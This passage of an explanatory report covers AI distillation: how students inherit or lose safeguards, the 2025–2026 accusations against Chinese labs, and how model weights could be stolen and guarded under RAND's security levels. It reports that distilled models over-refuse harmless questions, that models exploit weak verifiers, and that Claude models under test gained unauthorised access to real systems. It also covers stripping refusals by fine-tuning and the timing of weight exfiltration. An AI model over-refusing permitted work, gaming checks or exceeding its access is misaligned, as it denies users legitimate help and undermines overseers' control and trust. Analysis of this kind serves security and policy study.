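| Raoof and colleagues, 32 billion weights | Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 29.1 | 54.0 |
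| Raoof and colleagues, 32 billion weights | Programming in several languages (Aider Polyglot) | 28.9 | 32.4 |

The untrained model scored below one per cent on school mathematics, which suggests that it was not answering in the expected form, so the large rise may overstate how much its mathematics improved. Still, training on questions and answers without the reasoning raised the score only to 3.4 per cent, so the reasoning traces did make a large difference. On the harder problems, training without the reasoning reached 11.3 per cent, and the traces added at most five points.

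A student may also learn to reason at length without learning which problems call for it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares the length of models' reasoning with the time people take on the same problems. The correlation was 0.640 for R1 but 0.341 for the distilled students, down from 0.534 before distillation. The statistical evidence is modest, because the difference between R1 and the students was only just significant.

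These experiments suggest that distillation works best when the student already has most of the knowledge but lacks practice in applying it. A developer with a strong base model therefore gains more from the same traces than one with a weak base model, so absorptive capacity matters here too.

### Do distilled models lose the teacher's safeguards?

Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (2026), warn that distillation can copy a model's capabilities without the safeguards that limit misuse. This can happen when a copier asks only about mathematics and programming, because the answers will include few refusals from which the student model can learn when to refuse. But the safeguards are not always lost. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models produced less toxic text as training went on, because they had picked up ChatGPT's tendency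 to refuse.

Later results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled models leaked private information in 49.7 per cent of attacks of one kind, compared with 96.5 per cent for ordinary instruction-trained models. However, they refused 32 per cent of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5 per cent, so a model that refuses more often is not necessarily better at recognising danger.

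Training a student model on refusals can even make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became easier to trick into harmful answers after learning from the safe responses of OpenAI's o1-mini, which had itself been tricked only 3.1 per cent of the time. The students may have copied the wording of the refusals without the reasoning behind them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) offers some support for this, as it found that whether one student distilled from R1 refused depended largely on the opening sentence of its reasoning.

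Bad habits can transfer too. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes student models trained by teacher models that tended to delete things. One group of students chose deletion 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent without that teacher, although the rate in separate training runs ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent. Earlier research had found such transfer through apparently unrelated data, mostly when teacher and student shared a base model. Someone copying a closed American model would normally use a different base, but *Imprinting* (2026) examines behaviour that passes between different base models through ordinary tasks.

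Developers can put safeguards back. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that training on short, standard refusals can restore a reasoning model's tendency to refuse, but may considerably weaken its reasoning. Some protections run outside the model's weights. Guo and colleagues rated R1's own safety as moderate, similar to GPT-4o's, and better with a separate risk control system. A student model does not acquire such a system from the teacher's answers, so the copier would have to build one.

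### Can a student pass its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the target model's abilities roughly set an upper limit for its imitators. This is a reasonable rule for an imitator that learns from one model's unfiltered answers, but it fails when the imitator has another source of information.

One such source is a group of teachers. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models of the same design, using only the correct answers, and averaged their predictions. One of these models typically classified 58.9 per cent of short stretches of sound correctly, and the ten together classified 61.1 per cent correctly. A student trained on the group's probabilities got 60.8 per cent right. A student of several language models could similarly learn programming from one and mathematics from another.

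Correct answers also help the student. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that a student as large as its teacher can equal or outperform the teacher when it learns from the teacher's probabilities alongside the true labels. A computer can check many of a language model's answers in mathematics and programming. If a teacher solves a certain problem in 30 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution in ten attempts is about 97 per cent. A student trained only on the correct solutions may then solve such problems more reliably than the teacher, though checking can't help with problems the teacher never solves.

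A student model has to learn from its own attempts at problems that no teacher model can solve. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. Guo and colleagues report 77.9 per cent for the finished model in their own table. The pretraining data already contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning and some answers written by OpenAI models, but most of the improvement came after pretraining, when the model was learning from its own solutions, which were checked automatically.

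Commercial models may already have overtaken their teachers. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and largely credits good distillation from internal versions of Opus. If he is right, Anthropic did this while controlling the data, the teacher and every later stage of training, whereas an outside copier has much less to work with.

The strongest model is not always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that models trained on answers from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, outperformed those trained on answers from R1 by 1.9 percentage points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics. Yet R1 itself scored 8 to 23 points higher than QwQ-32B on three of the tests used to compare them. In 2026, Raoof and colleagues again found that the highest-scoring model was not necessarily the best teacher. A copier with access to the leading American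 model may therefore gain less than that model's test scores suggest.

### Does the copier get a product or know-how?

Distillation can reproduce much of a model's behaviour in a new model, but the original's answers do not reveal how its developers chose its data, ordered the stages of training or fixed runs that went wrong. Wildeford and Bearman compare distillation to eating a famous restaurant's dish hundreds of times until one has worked out the recipe. This overstates what the copier learns, because they use "recipe" to mean the research, computing and data behind the model.

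The copier collects examples of good behaviour and trains a model on them, which then behaves similarly on comparable tasks. This copies the original model only partly, whereas stealing its weights copies all of it. The copier saves mainly on expert labour. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that American developers pay specialists large sums to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Collecting a model's answers is a much cheaper way to get similar material.

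A developer that distils another model still has to build the rest of the training pipeline. Reinforcement learning requires environments (tasks in which the model can act and receive a result) and verifiers (programs that decide whether it succeeded). A model will exploit a badly designed verifier instead of learning the task. The student must also generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power in this kind of training. Lambert expects distillation to contribute a shrinking share of final performance as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

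DeepSeek's results illustrate the judgement involved. When its engineers fine-tuned an early version of R1 on a small set of example solutions, the model became better at following instructions but scored 59.0 per cent on the mathematics competition, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9. A further round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0. A copier with only R1's answers could not have known that the examples would lower the score, or that the next stage would recover most of the loss.

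Even published weights leave such things out. Raoof and colleagues note that DeepSeek released its V4 model with a paper of more than 50 pages, but that only two paragraphs described the training data. They ran more than 100 controlled experiments to find out which data produced good agents. Some obvious ideas failed, such as rewriting the tasks to make them harder. Like the builders of the TEA laser, they had to learn by trial which features mattered.

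It is still uncertain how much unauthorised distillation speeds up a competitor. Toner told the senators that public information did not show how much it helped Chinese developers, but she thought it unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. Beren expects that losing access to American models would not hamper them much, since they could hire their own experts and already have the means to do reinforcement learning. Beren has a stake in the question because Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, but Lambert reached a similar view of the technical work. The gain is probably largest when a developer enters a field where it has no good examples, because an initial set of the teacher model's solutions gives reinforcement learning something to improve.

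Wildeford and Bearman raise a stronger objection to treating distillation as mere product copying. Developers increasingly use AI models to write software, generate training data and run evaluations. A student model that programs well can help its owner build the environments and verifiers that the teacher's answers did not supply. The copied product would then help the copier acquire know-how faster, although the copier's researchers would still have to decide what to build and recognise when it was not working.

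## Who has copied American AI models this way, and how good is the evidence?

OpenAI, Anthropic and three US government agencies have between them accused six Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation. There is fairly good evidence that people linked to some of these companies collected millions of answers, although most of it comes from the accusers' private records. The evidence on how much those answers improved the companies' models is much weaker.

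### The accusations, 2025–2026

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg article in Taipei Times (2026). Sources differ on what they concluded. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek "may" have used its data. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports that both companies claimed more firmly that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT.

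OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026. It wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers, and linked most of the distillation it saw to China and some to Russia.

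On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report on misuse of Google's Gemini models. In one campaign, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. The range of questions suggested that the sender wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google said that it had detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It blamed private companies and researchers around the world for distillation but named no company or country. Yusuf Mahmood nevertheless told a House committee in April 2026 that Google had accused Chinese companies, and Toner testified in similar terms about the reports of all three American developers.

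Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three companies allegedly used resellers. One reseller's network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once.

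DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and to grade answers against a list of criteria. It also asked for politically safe versions of questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Moonshot concentrated on programming, data analysis and agents that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax collected examples of programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

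Anthropic also accused Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It said that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named these four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also made the strongest claim so far, that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and "not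 merely a supplement".

### How much text the companies collected

Only Anthropic has published figures for each company. They cover only Claude, so they would be low for a company that mainly copied OpenAI's models. The last column is based on an assumed average of 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic disclosed them | Tokens at 2,000 per exchange |
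|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | 0.3 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | 6.8 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | 26 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 | 57.6 billion |

DeepSeek, the company that OpenAI singled out, accounts for about 1 per cent of the February total of 16 million exchanges. The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer working with an AI agent could plausibly reach in a few weeks, so the volume on a typical account was not suspicious in itself. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

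At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it pretrained V3, the model underlying R1. An exchange in which an agent works through a large program can be much longer. But even at 20,000 tokens each, the exchanges by all three companies would total only about 2 per cent of V3's pretraining data.

This comparison may understate how useful the answers were, because a copier usually adds them in the later stages of training, which need far less data. The 32 billion tokens exceed Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set. Raoof and colleagues trained their agent model on 100,000 records, fewer than DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, although one record could contain many exchanges. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of the value of the grading requests, since a grade can be a single number.

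### What the records can prove

The number of exchanges is the strongest part of the case, because a developer's servers receive every request and can log it. Anthropic gave technical indicators to other laboratories and the authorities, but its public post contains only totals, descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt, so outsiders cannot check the count.

Anthropic also had to work out who was behind the false accounts. It claimed "high confidence" in identifying all three companies, based on internet addresses, technical infrastructure and metadata, the information that accompanies a request. The metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If Anthropic identified these employees correctly, this is strong evidence, much better than a shared internet address. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published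 product plans. The totals for each company are less certain, because resellers mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and Anthropic could have assigned some to the wrong company when it separated them.

Some requests may also have had a purpose other than distillation. A Chinese engineer who uses Claude to fix a program breaks Anthropic's regional rules without distilling anything. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software, and that it inserted instructions to make the tool misidentify itself as a MiniMax product. Anthropic said that the requests it counted differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, but it did not explain how it had treated ordinary programming work.

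OpenAI's memo, which the legal website Just Security treats as corroboration of Anthropic's account, adds evidence from a separate platform. Some of Anthropic's industry partners had also seen the same actors. However, the memo's detailed allegations concern DeepSeek, which had the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's count. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with those they accused. Anthropic used its post to argue for limits on chip exports, which it already supported, and in its letter about Alibaba it asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible.

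An API's records don't show what a customer did with the answers. The companies probably trained on them, since few other purposes require so many similar requests. It is much harder to work out how much this improved a model. The best test would be to train the model twice, with and without the American outputs, which only its developer could do. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign before the model was released, but its post doesn't estimate the improvement.

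Weak results on particular tests are poor evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Moonshot's K3 model may rely on distillation, citing scores close to those of leading American models on popular tests but far behind in cybersecurity and mathematics. American developers restrict answers about hacking, so a model trained on their models' answers might well be weak in cybersecurity. But so would a model whose developer had neglected the subject. The weakness in mathematics is harder to explain by distillation, because the agencies list mathematics among the skills that Moonshot copied.

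### Which models could have trained R1?

In the advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek had distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before most of the twelve existed. The table compares ten of them with DeepSeek's releases.

| American model in the advisory | First public release | DeepSeek models it could have helped train |
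|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7, two Gemini 2.5 previews and Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 | Revised versions of V3 and R1 |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | Later versions of V3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | V3.2, finished in December 2025 |

The other two appear as "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names OpenAI used. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both released in April 2025, though "GPT-4 Mini" could also mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024.

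Most of the list is possible if "R1 and V3" includes later versions. FDD reports that after DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, some developers accused it of using Gemini, which fits the two Gemini previews on the list. Even then, the period would have to extend to at least late September to include Claude Sonnet 4.5, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

Of the twelve models listed in the advisory, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini were available in time to help produce the R1 that alarmed American companies in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used these for ordinary fine-tuning examples or for grading, but none of them was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model, but it is not on the list. The advisory therefore adds little support to the original suspicion that DeepSeek had copied R1's reasoning from OpenAI.

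Similar questions apply to the section on Moonshot. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing wide reuse, so training on its answers would not normally be unauthorised. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and switched off access for part of that summer after the US government imposed export controls on it. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. In that time, Fable 5's answers could have contributed to the last stages of K3's training, but they are very unlikely to have contributed much to the pretraining of a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

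### Chinese papers that describe distillation

Some of the best evidence that outputs from American models have entered Chinese ones comes from Chinese researchers. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

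In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and fine-tuned a Qwen model on them. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming work among several agents.

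These papers are better evidence of training than server records, because the researchers describe what they did with the answers. But the work they describe is much more modest than the campaigns in the American accusations. The Shanghai researchers openly reported using thousands of examples to adapt a model that somebody else had trained. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

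A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can pay for an American model to solve a difficult problem once, then train its own systems on the answer repeatedly. This is especially useful to a developer short of computing power.

The review also found that eight Chinese government bodies issued a policy on AI in manufacturing in January 2026 that supported distillation for industrial use, and that the cities of Shanghai and Shenzhen encouraged ways to reduce computing needs. None of the government documents told companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. This fits the agencies' claim that the government probably knew of the practice, but it is not evidence that the government directed the campaigns.

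### Is distillation the "core" of Chinese AI development?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of the six companies' work. An American official told Reuters that the American government considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

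The companies' published research supports the second view. Moonshot says it built K3 on two of its own designs for passing information between parts of the network, called Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. It could not have copied these designs from Claude's answers. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model*, Moonshot trained the earlier K2.5 on about 15 trillion additional tokens. The 6.8 billion tokens in the table are less than 0.05 per cent of that.

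Moonshot also developed a reinforcement learning method for K2.5 that teaches one agent to divide a job among as many as 100 others. Early in training, the method rewards the agent for having the others work at the same time, and later it puts more weight on the quality of the result. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiments with R1-Zero are further evidence of original work.

A company can describe its inventions in published papers and leave out where its fine-tuning data came from. The papers therefore cannot rule out heavy distillation in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good data may matter most. But they show that the companies do a great deal of difficult work that distillation cannot replace. For MiniMax and Alibaba, the number of exchanges suggests that American outputs were a substantial source of data. The public evidence falls well short of showing that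 distillation is the core of all six companies' development.

The agencies have a better point about cost. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's own report said. The agencies object that it also leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, but buying that data would have added little. Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet's output was $15 per million tokens in 2025, so even all 32 billion tokens would have cost about $480,000. The American developers bore the far larger expense of creating models able to write such answers.

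Companies probably differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing access would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Yet Anthropic attributes the largest campaign in its figures to Alibaba, so having other data evidently does not remove the incentive to copy.

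### China's reply and the American use of Chinese models

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory on 9 September 2026. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. An American official told Reuters that Chinese officials had given a similar defence when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, but had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

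Chen and Li also complain that the advisory offered no evidence. The agencies named models, dates and methods, but did not include the underlying records in their passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot. They may have classified reasons for this, but readers have to take the attribution on trust. The ministry's answer is also incomplete, because even though distillation is common, that does not settle whether these companies used false accounts to do it.

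Beijing had countered in July that American companies train their models on the outputs of Chinese ones, according to *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026), an AFP article in Deccan Chronicle. At least one American company, Thinking Machines Lab, had done so. The company, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling on 15 July. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says the company pretrained Inkling independently but began its fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Inkling's architecture drew on DeepSeek-V3, according to a Financial Times report cited in 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*.

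Thinking Machines had also learned from Chinese work, but it did not need false accounts because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights. Sequoia Capital describes using K2.5's outputs as lawful, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit similar use of their models' outputs. Beijing is right that American companies distil Chinese models, but this example was not unauthorised.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the company's model as "trained from scratch", although it learned partly from a Chinese model, Moonshot's K2.5. A Chinese developer that collected some answers from Claude may likewise have done most of its own work. If Moonshot used Claude's answers to train K2.5, some of Claude's behaviour could also have reached Inkling indirectly, but neither Anthropic's post nor the advisory names K2.5 as a model trained this way.

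### American companies' own training data

Critics also accuse American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their models on other people's work without asking. For example, the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO are suing Anthropic in two cases, and BMG has filed a third. They allege that Anthropic trained Claude on song lyrics it had copied without a licence. One of the suits covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic argues that the copying was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Beren argues more broadly that Chinese developers are not doing anything qualitatively different from Western ones.

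The two kinds of copying do have a lot in common. Songwriters and AI developers both put labour or money into producing text, and both object when someone else trains a commercial product on it. Anthropic complains that rivals avoid the cost of research, much as the publishers complain that Anthropic avoided the cost of a licence. The publishers may have the stronger legal claim, because they own copyrights, whereas Anthropic relies mainly on its terms of service.

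Anthropic says that the Chinese companies got access by opening accounts under false pretences after it had refused to serve them, whereas the publishers complain of copying without a licence. The objection is a good reason to doubt American companies when they present distillation as uniquely wrong, but it does not affect whether their server records are accurate or whether the Chinese companies broke Anthropic's terms of use.

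## Can a model's weights or a laboratory's methods be stolen?

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, whereas a distiller has to train an imitation on the answers they can collect. Weights are hard to steal because the files are large and developers keep them on guarded servers. Knowledge of how to make a model is spread among many people and documents, and individual ideas can leak in conversation.

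### What a thief gains and still lacks

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying its developer, who can't see the questions or cut off access. The American research organisation RAND concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the thief would otherwise need only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, and the thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Training a model costs far more, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

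The thief also escapes many safeguards, because the filters that block dangerous requests usually run outside the weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 as well. Developers train some refusals into the weights, but a thief can remove much of that training by fine-tuning.

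Stolen weights would also make distillation easier, because the thief could see the token probabilities and reasoning traces that an API normally hides, and could query the model as often as their computers allowed. But like R1's published weights, stolen weights would come without a record of how the developer trained the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, notes that weights can reveal some of the developer's techniques. A thief who could not pretrain a better model would still have to steal the next one, much as the designers of the Soviet Ryad computers depended on IBM's next specification.

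### How long would it take to copy the weights?

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, or about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second. A three-terabyte model would take almost three days at the slower speed. A thief who can run programs on the server could halve the time by first rounding each weight to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

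Defenders can slow the transfer greatly by limiting how much data leaves the protected computers. For systems that face state hackers, RAND recommends using hardware, such as cables with limited capacity, to cap all outgoing data at perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For the one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13,000 bits a second, and the theft would take 20 years. A looser limit of one megabit a second may not help much, because copying would take about 93 days and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

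A strict limit is hard to combine with selling access to the model. If the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 2,000 tokens of output, at about four bytes each, they came to some 230 gigabytes in six weeks, more than four times the yearly allowance in this example. A developer could keep copies at several protected sites, each with its own allowance, but a thief who had broken into 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

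Network limits also don't prevent physical theft, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. RAND's stricter recommendations therefore include banning phones, laptops and memory sticks near the protected computers, and removing the computers' USB ports or filling them with glue.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from tricking employees to a military takeover. It then defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it. In the table, an independent layer is a defence that should hold even if all the others fail.

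| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, passwords with a second check |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, physical security keys |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, background checks, two independent layers |
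| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Level 4 covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, while level 5 covers the few that the same state gives the highest priority. According to RAND's announcement of the report (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, compared with more than 80 per cent for the most capable state. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion and assume the target has only level 1 security.

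The levels are useful for comparison, but RAND did not intend them as a complete standard or a test that a company can officially pass. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about the top of the scale, where some thought the level 3 measures would suffice against anyone and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another, because a company may guard its main servers well and still lose the weights through a copy that somebody left on a less secure one.

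### How secure are OpenAI and Anthropic?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify this, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

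Neither company's reply amounted to a denial. Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* reports that Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more and said protecting advanced models was a matter of national security that required cooperation with governments. OpenAI called protecting its models a core priority and said it used several layers of defence, including AI.

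Anthropic's public commitments are consistent with the reported rating. Under the security standard for its more capable models, the company promises strong protection against most attackers who try to steal the weights, but excludes some of the most sophisticated. In its August 2026 risk report, it acknowledged that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Since RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminals, Anthropic could well fall short of it. How far short depends on what the company meant by "sophisticated", because an employee working for a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop than a disgruntled one.

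OpenAI's and Google's commitments are harder to place on the scale because they don't specify which attackers the companies expect to stop. In 2024 OpenAI announced a safety committee under its board and published details of how it secured its training systems, according to Ferra.ru's *Google и др. раскритиковали за слабую защиту ИИ*. Google told an American government agency that it had a robust security team and was setting up a committee to govern access to its models.

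### What better protection would cost

RAND suggests how many people the work would take, but does not estimate the total cost. Level 3 needs a security team of two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. A company with 5,000 employees would need 250. Level 4 needs about 100 people or more, including at least ten with direct experience of the most capable state hackers.

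Buildings could be a larger expense. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the isolation required at level 4, and noted that developers might have to change how they set up data centres. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*, Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the American government on AI security, warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because they could not be upgraded to the necessary standard.

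Slower research may worry the companies more. Rosen told the Financial Times that isolating systems, controlling suppliers and restricting employees' access would slow improvements to models and have a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Under RAND's level 4 measures, any change to the software that connects people to the weights would have to wait for a set period, such as 24 hours, so that several people had time to spot a malicious change. Popular machine-learning programs would probably fail the security review because they rely on so many other pieces of software, so a developer would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own. Some experts also wanted to authorise at most a few dozen people to use the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

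A company that accepted these delays alone could fall behind its competitors, which is an argument for imposing the same rules on every company. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more". Rosen wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with them. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for that level in AI data centres that researchers can still use productively.

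Some improvements should have been much easier. In 2024 RAND listed several measures that were not yet widely used but that developers could adopt within a year, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. If the Financial Times is right, two leading developers had still not fully reached level 3 more than two years later, and technical difficulty can explain only part of that delay.

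### Leaks, intrusions and unproven claims

RAND counted one clear case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model leaked irreversibly. A company can't recall a file once strangers have copied it. Both leaks began with people who had legitimate access, so they didn't test the developers' defences against a break-in. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone soon posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

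Other intruders have obtained technical details or access to a model, but not its weights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum the previous year and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, without reaching the systems where it built its models. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the filters that block biological requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

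Isolation can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under test reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because another company's test environment was misconfigured. As in the contractors' case, the weakness lay with a supplier and no weights were stolen. RAND's level 3 requires any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer.

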